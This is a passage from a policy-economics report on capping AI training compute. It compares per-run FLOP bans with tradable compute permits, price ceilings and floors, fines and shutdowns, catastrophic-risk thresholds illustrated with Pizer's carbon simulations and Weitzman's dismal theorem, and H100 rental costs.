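The $10^{24}$ FLOP ban in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence applies to each training run, not to total compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a similar treaty in 2023 that would globally ban AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of compute. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes limits of $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper describes a global "pause button", want tamper-proof FLOP limits built into chips, along with licences and caps on production.

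If today's largest training runs are close to $10^{27}$ FLOP, as Bornstein and Bedi report, Aguirre's training limit starts to bind at about that size. The draft agreement rules out runs a thousand times smaller. Both are prohibitions, so a developer cannot pay to exceed them.

Permits for total compute would not prevent a firm from doing a very large training run. Suppose a chip does about $10^{18}$ useful FLOP an hour, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP then takes a million chip-hours, and permits for it would cost only $4 million at the $4 price in the earlier example. A firm that bought all 60 million permits issued in one month could do a run 60 times that size without exceeding the cap. Trading makes this easier because it moves compute to whoever will pay most.

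A limit on each run has the opposite gap, because it does not by itself stop a developer from doing a hundred runs just below the line or using far more compute on inference. A regulator who fears one very large model needs a limit per run. A limit on the total makes more sense if the danger is the compute available for a later race, as in Plan A. A regulator who fears both would need both limits, and a price ceiling on the total would not have to apply to the size of a run.

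### A fine is also a price

If a prohibition is enforced with a fine, a firm can treat the fine as the price of exceeding the cap. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a forbidden training run, and the fine is $1 billion. The expected cost of breaking the rule is then $200 million. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will break the rule whenever the run is worth more than that, just as it would buy an exemption for $200 million. In general, a fine of $D$ with a detection chance of $q$ creates a hidden price ceiling of $qD$.

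The same thing happens in a permit market. In the earlier example, when a chip-hour is worth $2 more than expected, permits under a hard cap of 60 million should trade at $6. But if the fine is $20 an hour and the regulator catches one in four hidden hours, running an hour without a permit costs $5 on average, so nobody will pay more than $5 for a permit. The hard cap then works much like a cap with a $5 price ceiling.

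| Rule | Total use | Expected payment for going over | Excess hours the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 million with perfect enforcement | 60 million | None | None |
| Cap of 60 million with a $5 price ceiling | 70 million | $50 million | 10 million |
| Cap of 60 million with a $20 fine and one hour in four caught | 70 million | $50 million | 2.5 million |

Firms use the same amount of compute under the announced price ceiling as under the fine, and pay the same on average. But the regulator knows how much compute they use under the ceiling, while under the fine it finds only a quarter of the excess and firms have a reason to spend money hiding the rest. A regulator that expects to rely on fines may do better to sell extra permits openly, unless it can raise the fine or the detection rate enough to make firms comply with the cap.

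A fixed fine also costs less per chip-hour as the violation grows. If the expected fine is $200 million, exceeding the cap by 10 million chip-hours costs $20 an hour, while exceeding it by 200 million costs $1 an hour. If marginal damage rises with use, a regulator wants the opposite. A fine for each chip-hour or FLOP over the cap avoids this problem.

The hidden price also differs between firms. If the fine is $1 billion, a firm with a 5% chance of getting caught faces an expected fine of $50 million, and one with a 50% chance faces $500 million. Compute then goes to the firms that are best at hiding it, which are not necessarily the ones that value it most. A small firm may also be unable to pay the fine. If it has only $100 million, it cannot lose more than that, so a 20% chance of being fined costs it at most $20 million on average.

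Very valuable runs are harder to deter. If a run is worth $50 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine has to exceed $250 billion to deter it. High permit prices also raise the fine needed, because they increase what a firm gains by evading the cap. A firm in Plan A that hides a robot saves $200,000, so with a 20% chance of detection the fine must be above $1 million per robot.

A regulator can partly close this loophole by making violators give up the missing permits the following year, on top of the fine. Total use over the two years then stays within the cap, at least for the hours the regulator finds. For carbon this works fairly well, because a ton saved next year roughly makes up for a ton emitted this year. It works badly for a training run, because if the run has produced a dangerous model, using less compute next year does not undo it.

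### Shutting down the excess

A forced shutdown prevents the firm from getting the model it wanted. Suppose a forbidden training run costs $500 million and will bring in $2.5 billion if it finishes, for a profit of $2 billion. A 20% chance of a $1 billion fine lowers the expected profit to $1.8 billion, and the firm keeps the model even if the regulator catches it. A 20% chance that the regulator stops the run just before the end lowers the expected profit to $1.5 billion. The firm would probably go ahead in either case, but under the shutdown rule there is a 20% chance that the model is never finished.

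Shutdown on its own deters this firm only if the chance of detection is above 80%. If the run would bring in $25 billion, the chance has to be above 98%. Detection rates this high may be realistic for very large runs, because those runs need so many chips in one place. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect. A regulator would be much less likely to find a small run, or one spread over many sites.

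Limits built into the chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would block compute above the cap without waiting for an inspection. A firm could still exceed the cap by paying to defeat the limit, but the regulator would neither set nor collect that price. If one firm found a cheap way to defeat the limit and others copied it, the price would fall for everyone at once.

No regulator can fine a state that breaks the deal or send in the police, so Plan A relies on the threat of destruction. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, if the deal breaks down, any compute built since the deal began is destroyed through kill switches that the rival controls. Hamamoto adds that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each is exposed to the other's military. A country that leaves the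 deal would lose much of the compute it hoped to race with, and could not pay to keep it. The threat suits a complete breakdown much better than a small overshoot, which a rival might tolerate rather than put its own data centres at risk.

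## Deciding whether a cap may yield to a price when the damage could be catastrophic

Roberts and Spence's case for a price ceiling assumes that damage rises smoothly. If exceeding 60 units would cause a catastrophe in the base example, adding a price ceiling of 65 to the cap of 50 would cause it whenever compute is worth 30 more than expected, because the regulator would sell enough extra permits to pass 60 units. Whether a regulator should sell extra permits at all then depends on what it knows about where the danger starts and whether the extra compute is worth the added risk.

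### The case for a cap that never yields

A price ceiling may add compute when compute is most dangerous, because firms buy extra permits only when compute is worth more to them than the ceiling price. In a carbon market, a cold winter can push up permit prices, but a ton emitted that winter does the same damage as any other. A jump in demand for compute is more likely to come from AI becoming more capable. Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI's possible gains and dangers are correlated, since the AI that could greatly raise living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival.

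Suppose that in the base example marginal damage rises and falls by 30 along with the marginal value of compute. In the high case, marginal value is $130 - Q$ and marginal damage is $Q + 30$. In the low case, they are $70 - Q$ and $Q - 30$. The two are equal at 50 units in both cases, so a hard cap of 50 is always right, and the price ceiling and floor both do harm. If damage shifts by more than value does, the regulator should tighten the cap when demand is high, but a price ceiling loosens it.

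Payments for extra permits also cannot undo an irreversible loss. A polluter's payments can compensate people downwind, but nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, and no payment can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. The regulator could instead spend the money on prevention. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to fund safety research. But research takes time and may fail, while a firm can use its extra permits at once.

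Finally, a regulator that does not know how high demand could go cannot set a price that is certain to keep firms below a threshold. In the base example, a ceiling of 70 would keep them at 60 units when the value of compute is 30 above expectation. If the value turned out to be 40 above, they would use 70 units at the same price, and the regulator would have needed a ceiling of 80 to keep them at 60. A hard cap limits use regardless of demand, provided that the regulator can enforce it.

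### When the regulator knows the threshold

These arguments are strong against unlimited sales at a fixed price but weaker against selling a fixed number of extra permits. Suppose the regulator knows that going beyond 60 units causes a catastrophe costing $K$ on top of the ordinary damage. With the cap at 50, it can offer ten extra permits at the ceiling price of 65 and then stop.

When the value of compute is high, firms buy all ten permits and use 60 units. The permit price rises to 70 because firms want more permits than are available. Compared with the best outcome if there were no threshold, the loss is 25, while a hard cap of 50 would lose 225. Ten permits therefore capture 200 of the 225 that unlimited sales would gain if there were no catastrophe. Unlimited sales would gain the last 25 but cause damage of $K$, so they make sense only if $K$ is less than 25, which is too small for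 a catastrophe.

The limit on sales also holds if demand is higher than expected. If demand is 40 above expectation, firms still use 60 units and the permit price rises to 80. But the regulator needs an accurate count of compute. If firms hide 5% of their use, 60 reported units are really about 63. A careful regulator would therefore sell fewer than ten permits, to keep use some way below the threshold.

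### When nobody knows where the threshold is

For AI, nobody knows how much compute is too much. Suppose that firms have used 50 units before without disaster, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. Each unit beyond 50 then adds a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe, and an expected cost of $K/50$. Marginal damage is $Q$ up to 50 units and $Q + K/50$ after that. When the value of compute is high, the best total is where

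$$130 - Q = Q + \frac{K}{50}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = 65 - \frac{K}{100}$$

| Cost of the catastrophe, $K$ | Added damage per extra unit | Best price ceiling | Best use when value is high | Chance of catastrophe at that use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 75 | 55 | 10% |
| 1,500 or more | 30 or more | Sell no extra permits | 50 | None |

Once $K$ reaches 1,500, the regulator should sell no extra permits. This threshold is low. The best possible net benefit from compute in this example averages 2,650 per period, so a catastrophe that destroyed little more than half of one period's benefit would reach it. Extinction would also destroy the benefits of every later period.

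The figure of 1,500 depends on how much each extra unit raises the chance of catastrophe. At 50 units, one more unit is worth 80 to firms and does 50 of ordinary damage, which leaves a gain of 30. Selling the first extra permit is worthwhile only if the added chance of catastrophe, multiplied by $K$, is less than 30. If there were only a 1% chance that a threshold existed, each extra unit would add a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe, and the regulator should sell extra permits if $K$ were below 150,000.

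The answer also changes if 50 units are not known to be safe. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between zero and 100, and $K$ is 3,000. Every unit, including those under the cap, now adds a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, or 30 in expected damage. The best totals fall from 35, 50 and 65 to 20, 35 and 50. The regulator can reach all three with a cap of 35, a price floor of 50 and a price ceiling of 80. A hard cap of 35 would lose 150 on average, the same as the hard cap of 50 lost in the case without a catastrophe. The danger makes the whole scheme stricter, but the ceiling is worth as much as before because units above the cap add the same risk as units below it.

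A regulator therefore has to ask whether the risk rises suddenly at the cap. If the cap marks the limit of what experience has shown to be safe, the risk begins with the first extra permit, and selling extra permits is hard to justify. There is no such sudden rise if the cap is a compromise within a range of risky totals. Compute probably resembles this second case more over time, because better algorithms can make last year's safe amount dangerous this year. A limit on the size of a single training run, set just above the largest run so far, is closer to the first case.

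### Pizer's climate simulations

Economists had the same argument about global warming. Pizer's earlier simulations, in which a carbon tax did much better than permits, assumed gradual damage, and critics objected that he had left out catastrophes. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, put them in. He used a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, with 13 uncertain parameters and more than a thousand possible combinations of their values. In the model, warming of $T$ degrees Celsius destroys this share of each year's output:

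$$\frac{D_0\,(T/3)^{h}}{1 + D_0\,(T/3)^{h}}$$

- $D_0$ is roughly the share lost at three degrees, 1.3% in the central case.
- $h$ is the exponent, which sets how suddenly damage rises beyond three degrees.

With a damage exponent of 2, six degrees of warming costs 4.9% of output, and with an exponent of 6 it costs 45%. Pizer's catastrophic case uses an exponent of 12, which leaves losses at 1.3% at three degrees but raises them to about 29% at four and 86% at five.

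For each exponent, Pizer searched for the best carbon tax and the best permit cap over the 50 years from 2010. The regulator had to choose the whole path in advance and could not revise it. Pizer assumed that emissions would fall to 6 billion tons of carbon a year after 2060 at no cost, so that choices in the distant future would not dominate the results.

| | Gradual damage (exponent 2) | Catastrophic damage (exponent 12) |
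|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of the best tax | $138 billion | Over $34 trillion |
| Net benefit of the best cap | $20 billion | Over $600 billion more than the tax |
| Best tax per ton of carbon in 2010 | About $8 | $35 |
| Best tax per ton of carbon in 2060 | $30 | Over $500 |
| Best cap in 2010 | 13 billion tons | 10 billion tons |
| Best cap in 2060 | Nearly 34 billion tons | Under 8 billion tons |

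The tax outperformed the cap until the exponent reached 6. Above that, the cap did better, as one would expect from Weitzman's 1974 comparison of slopes, but never by more than 10% of the total gain. In the catastrophic case, the difference was less than 2%.

Pizer gives two reasons why the difference is so small. First, both policies prevent the catastrophe, and preventing it is worth far more than the money saved by choosing the cheaper policy. With no policy, there is a 5% chance in the model that warming will destroy more than half of output by 2100. Second, a cap on emissions does not control temperature. In the model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the planet by 1.46 to 4.39 degrees. To be safe at the high end of that range, the regulator has to set the cap lower than it will usually need to be. The tax has a similar drawback because it has to be high enough for the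 cases in which emissions are hardest to cut.

Pizer also considered an unknown threshold. If the estimate of its location has a standard deviation of three degrees, expected damage rises about as gradually as in the quadratic case instead of jumping, though from a much higher level. The unknown threshold between zero and 100 had a similar smoothing effect in the base example. Pizer left this uncertainty out of the simulations, so his results assume that the regulator knows where the danger starts, which favours the cap.

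The percentages overstate the case for a price. In dollars, the cap's advantage in the catastrophic case is about five times the tax's advantage in the gradual case. The tax in the catastrophic case also had to exceed $500 a ton, some 17 times the best level for gradual damage. A price ceiling set without regard to catastrophe would do much worse. Pizer notes that the tax could rule out catastrophe only because his model has a finite number of possible outcomes. In reality, there may be no tax high enough to do so.

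A temporary overshoot is also more worrying for compute than for carbon, because a single training run might produce the dangerous system by itself.

Pizer did not simulate a hybrid with catastrophic damage, but the base example gives some idea of how one might perform. With a known threshold at 60 and a very large $K$, a pure charge has to be 70 to keep firms from crossing the threshold when the value of compute is high. Firms then use far too little compute the rest of the time, and the average loss is 550. The best hard cap is 50, with an average loss of 150. A cap of 50 with a floor of 35 and ten extra permits at the ceiling has an average loss of about 8. The example has only three possible shocks, so the size of the advantage means little, but it shows that a regulator can keep most of the benefit of a ceiling without relying on the price to prevent the catastrophe.

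### Compute is only a proxy, and a hard cap can fail

Pizer's point about temperature applies even more strongly to compute, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a capability that takes 60 units of compute to reach today. At the rates Barnett cites, reaching it will take between 1 and 20 units in a year. A cap that guaranteed safety for the whole year would therefore have to be below one unit.

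A real cap would not be that strict, so it would offer no guarantee either. This weakens the claim that a hard cap is safe and a price is not, but a hard cap still has an advantage. Under a price ceiling, the regulator is unsure both how much compute firms will use and how dangerous each unit will be. A hard cap removes the first uncertainty, which helps a lot if most of the risk comes from firms suddenly scaling up but little if most of it comes from better algorithms.

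A hard cap may also fail politically. When the value of compute is high in the base example, permits under a hard cap of 50 trade at 80, and firms have a strong reason to lobby against the cap or move their work to rivals abroad who do not slow down. If the government repealed the cap, firms would use 130 units, which would make catastrophe certain because the threshold is somewhere between 50 and 100.

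In this example, each extra permit adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so ten would bring it to 20%. Selling all ten would still make catastrophe less likely if it prevented a repeal that otherwise had a more than 20% chance of happening. To be worth selling, each permit has to reduce the chance of repeal by at least about two percentage points. Any figure for the chance of repeal is a political guess, and firms have an interest in exaggerating it. A government that often gives way under pressure has more reason to sell extra permits than one that keeps its rules.

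Evasion has a similar effect, since a weakly enforced fine already acts as a hidden price ceiling. Openly selling a limited number of extra permits would reveal some of the hidden use. It would not stop evasion once the permits ran out, so the regulator would still have to improve enforcement.

### What an added chance of extinction costs

The regulator needs a figure for $K$ to set a ceiling or rule one out. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If a person would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, for example, the implied value of a life is $10 million, which is about the figure American policymakers use, according to Jones.

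At $10 million per life, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion ($8 \times 10^{16}$). An added one-in-100-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $800 million. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP needs about a billion chip-hours if each chip does $10^{18}$ useful FLOP an hour.

| Added chance of extinction from the run | Expected cost | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
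| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $0.80 |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $8,000 |

The $5 ceiling in the two-firm example would cover the cost only if the run added less than about a 1-in-16-million chance of extinction. No existing method can measure risks that small. The chance of extinction is by far the most important input, because reasonable people disagree about it by many orders of magnitude.

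The value of a life makes less difference. At $5 million, the low end of Jones's range, the one-in-100-million chance costs $400 million, and at $15 million it costs $1.2 billion. An American figure may also be too high for the world, because poorer people can pay less to avoid a risk. In Jones's 2023 model, with a fairly standard degree of risk aversion, someone with half the consumption of an average American values a year of life at about a fifth as much in dollars. By the same formula, doubling everyone's consumption would raise the value of a life more than fourfold, so the price ceiling should rise if AI makes people much richer.

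Counting future people raises the price further. Jones's 2025 paper includes a case with one future generation, as large as the present one and with twice as much life ahead of each person, which triples the total and brings the cost to $2.4 billion. Counting a trillion future people at $10 million each would bring it to about $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue against basing public policy on such totals because, together with other plausible claims, the totals would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even when counting only the present generation. They put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about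 1%, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates.

Such risks are hard to turn into a price for compute, as a rough calculation shows. Jones's baseline is a 1% chance of extinction from AI over about ten years, which has an expected cost of $800 trillion. The 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could run for about 1.75 trillion chip-hours in those ten years. Spread evenly over those hours, the expected cost would be about $460 per chip-hour. With ten times as many chips, it would be $46, still far more than a chip-hour is worth to either firm in the two-firm example.

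Taken literally, that price would shut down almost all AI, including uses that carry no risk of extinction. The average is a poor guide because a few training runs may account for most of the danger. A regulator needs to know how much risk would be added by the compute that extra permits allow. That is a reason to exclude the largest training runs from any price ceiling and apply the ceiling only to compute that plausibly adds very little risk.

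A high value of life does not by itself justify unlimited sacrifice. Jones calculates how much of GDP society should spend each year to reduce the risk from AI, assuming that spending can remove at most half the risk and that a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The answer is 15.8% in the baseline, 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million, 20.2% if it is worth $15 million, and 29.5% if the future generation is included. But when he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best amount was zero in a third of 10 million simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Giving up compute for safety is likewise worthwhile only if it works.

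### How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

The calculation so far measures AI's benefits only by what firms will pay for compute, but the public might gain much more. In Jones's 2023 paper, society chooses between normal growth of 2% a year and AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly (close to logarithmic utility), society should accept a risk of up to 35%. The limit falls to 4.9% or 1.9% under more cautious assumptions.

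If AI also halves the death rate, the limits in the two cautious cases rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but a longer life is a benefit of the same kind as avoiding extinction.

These limits are far higher than one in 100 million, but they apply to a single decision to have transformative AI or never have it. A firm that buys extra permits brings such AI forward by a little at most. Halving a death rate of 1% a year would save about 40 million of the world's 8 billion people each year, or 3.3 million a month. Bringing that AI forward by a month would therefore save as many lives as an extinction risk of 1 in 2,400 would take in expectation. For a single day, the equivalent risk would be about 1 in 73,000.

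That is a serious argument for selling extra permits, and counting only the lives of people alive today makes it stronger. But it assumes that the extra compute would speed up medical progress and that waiting would not lower the risk. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the danger. If a month's delay lowered a 5% risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, more than twice as many as would be lost by waiting.

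### Whether the right price is infinite

Some people would reject every calculation of this kind because no finite price is high enough when the worst outcome is unlimited. The best-known version of this argument is the dismal theorem in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have few observations of extreme events, so they cannot know how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for this makes the probability distribution fat-tailed, so the chance of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. If the harm grows faster than the chance falls, the expected harm has no limit. Weitzman kept it finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, linked to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The result then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows.

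According to *What Is the Right Price for Carbon Emissions?* (Litterman 2013), Weitzman claims that it is impossible to put an upper bound on the right price of emissions. Applied to compute, this claim seems to rule out any price ceiling, but it would also set the cap at zero, because permits under the cap carry the same kind of risk. In the base example with a threshold anywhere between zero and 100, the best total falls as $K$ rises and reaches zero for every shock once $K$ is 13,000. A regulator that issues any permits has already accepted some chance of catastrophe in return for a finite benefit. Weitzman asked whether taking his principle too literally would "freeze all progress".

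The argument for a hard cap holds in one case. If the regulator knows that 50 units are safe and that the harm beyond that has no limit, it should set the cap at 50 and sell nothing more. For AI, the regulator would have to be confident that some amount of compute is safe however algorithms change, which is hard to justify.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the utility functions behind the theorem lead to absurd choices. Under those functions, governments should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however tiny the chance that it would hit. He also showed that a fat tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite, since the result depends on how fat the tail is and how strongly people dislike risk. Most importantly for a price ceiling, he pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice. An expected loss that is infinite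 whatever the regulator does gives the regulator no reason to prefer one policy to another. To choose between policies, the regulator has to know how much each one changes the chance of disaster.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and said the main lesson was how much any cost-benefit result depends on assumptions about extreme outcomes. Putting a limit on the harm makes the price finite, but the price still depends on where the limit is set. Litterman also reports the economist Robert Pindyck's objection that society faces too many possible catastrophes to respond strongly to all of them. Litterman favours a finite carbon price, no lower than the present value of the expected damage and perhaps well above it, because of the chance of something much worse.

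A regulator could likewise add a large premium to the ceiling price for compute. But the right ceiling for the training run above rises from $80 to $8,000 per chip-hour if the added chance of extinction rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. When the right price is that uncertain, limiting the number of extra permits gives more protection, because the limit still holds if the price is far too low.

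## Setting the cap, the ceiling and the floor

A regulator setting up a hybrid cap has to choose the cap, the price ceiling, the price floor and, if it limits the sale of extra permits, the number available. In the base example with a continuous shock, the best cap was 50 units, with a ceiling of 60 and a floor of 40. The cap and both prices depend on expected marginal damage at different levels of use. In practice, governments often start from what firms can afford.

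### The basis for each number

The cap comes from the quantity that the regulator thinks tolerable, the total amount of compute whose risk it would accept in ordinary conditions. The ceiling comes from expected marginal damage above the cap, and the floor from expected marginal damage below it. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, derived the exact conditions for a cap with a ceiling and no floor:

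$$\mathrm{E}\left[V(L,\theta)\mid \text{cap binds}\right] = D(L), \qquad p = \mathrm{E}\left[D(Q)\mid \text{firms buy at the ceiling}\right]$$

- $L$ is the cap and $p$ is the ceiling.
- $V(L,\theta)$ is the value of the last unit of compute when firms use $L$ units and the shock is $\theta$.
- $D(Q)$ is expected marginal damage when firms use $Q$ units.
- $\mathrm{E}[\,\cdot\mid\cdot\,]$ is an average over only those cases that meet the condition after the bar.

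The first condition means that the tolerable quantity of compute depends on its value as well as its danger. The cap is right if, on average across the cases where it binds, the last unit of compute is worth as much as the harm it does. The second condition sets the ceiling at the average marginal damage in the cases where firms exceed the cap. By the same reasoning, the floor is the average marginal damage in the cases where firms stay below the cap.

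In the base example, the shock ranges from −30 to +30, and firms buy extra permits at the ceiling price of 60 when the shock is above +10. They then use between 50 and 70 units, 60 on average, and the 60th unit does 60 of damage. At the floor, they use between 30 and 50 units, 40 on average. The ceiling is higher than 50, the damage done by the last unit under the cap, because it has to account for the damage from all the units firms might add.

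Without a floor, the best cap falls to 42.5 and the best ceiling to 57.5, and the average loss rises from 8.3 to 18.75. The cap is lower because it alone restrains firms when compute is worth little. Stranlund proved that the best cap with a ceiling is always below the best hard cap, and that the best ceiling is above the best single charge whenever marginal damage rises with use. If marginal damage is flat, the best ceiling equals the best single charge. When the damage curve is steeper, the best cap is larger and the best ceiling is higher, so firms use the ceiling less often.

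The right width for a collar may also depend on other regulations. Son (2017), in *Three Essays on the Theory of Environmental Regulation*, studied a pollutant whose control affects a second one that the government taxes. If firms replace one with the other, a cap on the first shifts swings in demand to the second, which strengthens the case for a steady price on the first. A cap on training compute alongside a tax on inference might work this way, because developers can use more inference to make up for less training. The collar on training should then be narrower, to keep the price steadier. But if training and inference rise together because larger models attract more users, Son's result favours a firmer cap.

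### Charging what industry will bear

Stranlund says that most authors who propose a ceiling do not work out its efficient level. He cites two carbon proposals, one with a ceiling of $10 a ton and one with a ceiling that starts at $7 and rises by 5% a year. Both ceilings are so low that firms would very probably have used them. A third proposal, by Robert Stavins, sets the ceiling so high that firms would almost never have used it.

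Suppose the regulator in the base example keeps its cap of 50 but sets the ceiling at 30, because firms say they can't afford more. Firms then buy extra permits five times out of six. When they do, they use 75 units on average, so the last unit does 75 of damage but costs them 30. The average loss is about 492, compared with 75 under a hard cap of 50.

With this ceiling, the cap has almost no effect on use. Tightening it from 50 to 20 would reduce average use by less than one unit, because firms would buy the missing permits at the ceiling price of 30 each. The change would mainly affect how much they pay. A government could announce an ambitious cap with a ceiling like this and effectively impose only a low tax.

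A ceiling can be well set even if firms often use it. Pizer's best hybrid for carbon in 2010 had a ceiling of about $7 a ton and a cap of 5 billion tons, well below the 8.5 billion that the world emitted in 1990, so firms would have needed extra permits in nearly every case. But he derived the $7 from estimates of climate damage, which he assumed was low and almost unrelated to any one year's emissions.

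Asking firms what they can afford also gives them a reason to appear less able to pay. Pizer warned that under a hard cap, firms might put off research and keep inefficient plants running to get governments to relax the cap. A fixed ceiling removes that motive because firms pay the same price whatever they claim about their costs, but the motive returns if the government bases the ceiling on those claims.

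### A ceiling can rescue a cap that is too tight

Pizer's best hybrid for carbon gained only about $2 billion more than his best tax, an improvement of 0.5%. Stranlund describes the version Pizer published in 2002 similarly, with the best price ceiling equal to the best tax and the government issuing far fewer permits than it would under a hard cap.

The hybrid matters much more when the cap is wrong. Pizer simulated a worldwide cap at the 1990 level of emissions, starting in 2010, with different ceilings.

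| Ceiling per ton of carbon | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| $5 | $181 billion |
| $20 | $272 billion |
| $50 | $146 billion |
| $100 | −$287 billion |
| $150 | −$739 billion |
| No ceiling | −$3,359 billion |

A ceiling of $50 turns a loss of more than $3 trillion into a gain, although the best price in Pizer's model stays below $50 for a century. A $100 ceiling still removes more than nine-tenths of the loss, even though there is barely a one-in-four chance that firms would buy any permits at that price in 2010. Most of the expected loss comes from a few cases in which the economy grows quickly and emissions are very expensive to cut. These cases are also why Pizer's best hard cap is so loose, at 13 billion tons.

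The part of this result that carries over best to compute is that a high ceiling still helps. In the base example, permits under a hard cap of 50 never trade above 80, so a ceiling above 80 has no effect and the average loss is 75, the same as under the hard cap alone. If the cap is right, that is the most a regulator can lose by setting the ceiling too high. Setting it too low can lead to a much larger loss, as the ceiling of 30 did.

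In Pizer's table, a ceiling that is too low looks fairly harmless, and even a $5 ceiling yields a gain. This result depends on his nearly flat damage curve. Around the best cap for 2010, the marginal cost curve is thousands of times as steep as the marginal damage curve. If compute has a steep damage curve, and especially if it has a catastrophic threshold, the regulator should prefer a ceiling that is too high to one that is too low.

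### What a ceiling costs a developer

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but training runs do not reach that speed. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40% utilisation. At that rate, a chip does about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour, compared with the round figure of $10^{18}$ in the earlier examples. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP then takes about 714 million chip-hours, or 100 days on roughly 300,000 chips. A ceiling of $1 per chip-hour adds about $0.7 billion to the cost if the developer has to buy permits for the whole run.

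The size of that run is realistic. Berg and Ho estimate that the largest run as of mid-2025 used around $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026) write that the largest runs are approaching $10^{27}$. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the lower price, renting the chips for the run costs about $2 billion.

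| Ceiling per H100-hour | Added cost of a $10^{27}$ FLOP run | Total with rent at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $5 | $3.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $20 | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| $100 | $71 billion | $73 billion |

A $1 ceiling would probably not stop a leading developer. It would raise the cost of the run by about a third, or $0.7 billion, but that is 0.3% of the roughly $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected as average American spending on AI hardware. Chips are also only part of the cost of a new model, since developers pay for researchers, data and failed experiments too. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has even less reason to give up its largest run. If a government ran the project itself, as in Berg and Ho's scenario, it would be paying the fee to itself.

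The same $1 per chip-hour is a heavier burden when it applies to all of a company's compute. Running 4 million H100-equivalents all year, roughly the upper limit for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at the end of 2025, takes 35 billion chip-hours. That compute would cost about $96 billion at the October price, and permits would add $35 billion. The companies might cut back on free services or speculative experiments, which are not the uses that most worry a regulator.

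A $1 ceiling may not reduce the use of chips that already exist. The owner of an H100 earns $2.74 an hour and pays perhaps 15 cents for electricity. If renters also need a permit costing $1 an hour, the owner can lower the rent to $1.74 and still earn more than by switching the chip off. Renters pay the same total as before, and every chip keeps running. Owners would have no reason to idle an H100 unless the ceiling passed about $2.60. A regulator that set the cap below the capacity of existing chips, with a ceiling of $1, would therefore sell permits for the whole difference. The ceiling would reduce compute only later, as lower rents led companies to buy fewer chips.

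A flat charge per chip-hour would also push developers towards faster chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's newer, faster B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. A charge of $1 per chip-hour adds about 11% to that price but 36% to the H100's. Pricing compute by the FLOP avoids this. A charge of $1 per H100-hour comes to about 70 cents per $10^{18}$ FLOP. Under a per-FLOP charge, developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's speed, would also pay for the additional FLOP.

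A ceiling that deters the largest runs therefore has to be many times the rental price. At $20 the run costs about $16 billion, which would make most companies reconsider, though perhaps not one that expects the run to make it the industry leader. Estimates of damage can justify prices this high if the added risk of catastrophe is large enough, but estimates of what firms can comfortably pay will not.

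### Why prices land on the floor or the ceiling

Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, found that the permit price in California's carbon market was very unlikely to spend most of its time between the floor and the ceiling, contrary to what a regulator might expect. They used only information available before the market opened to estimate where the price would end up over the market's first eight years, from 2013 to 2020. The floor started at $10.50 a ton, and a reserve of extra permits went on sale at prices from $40 to $50.

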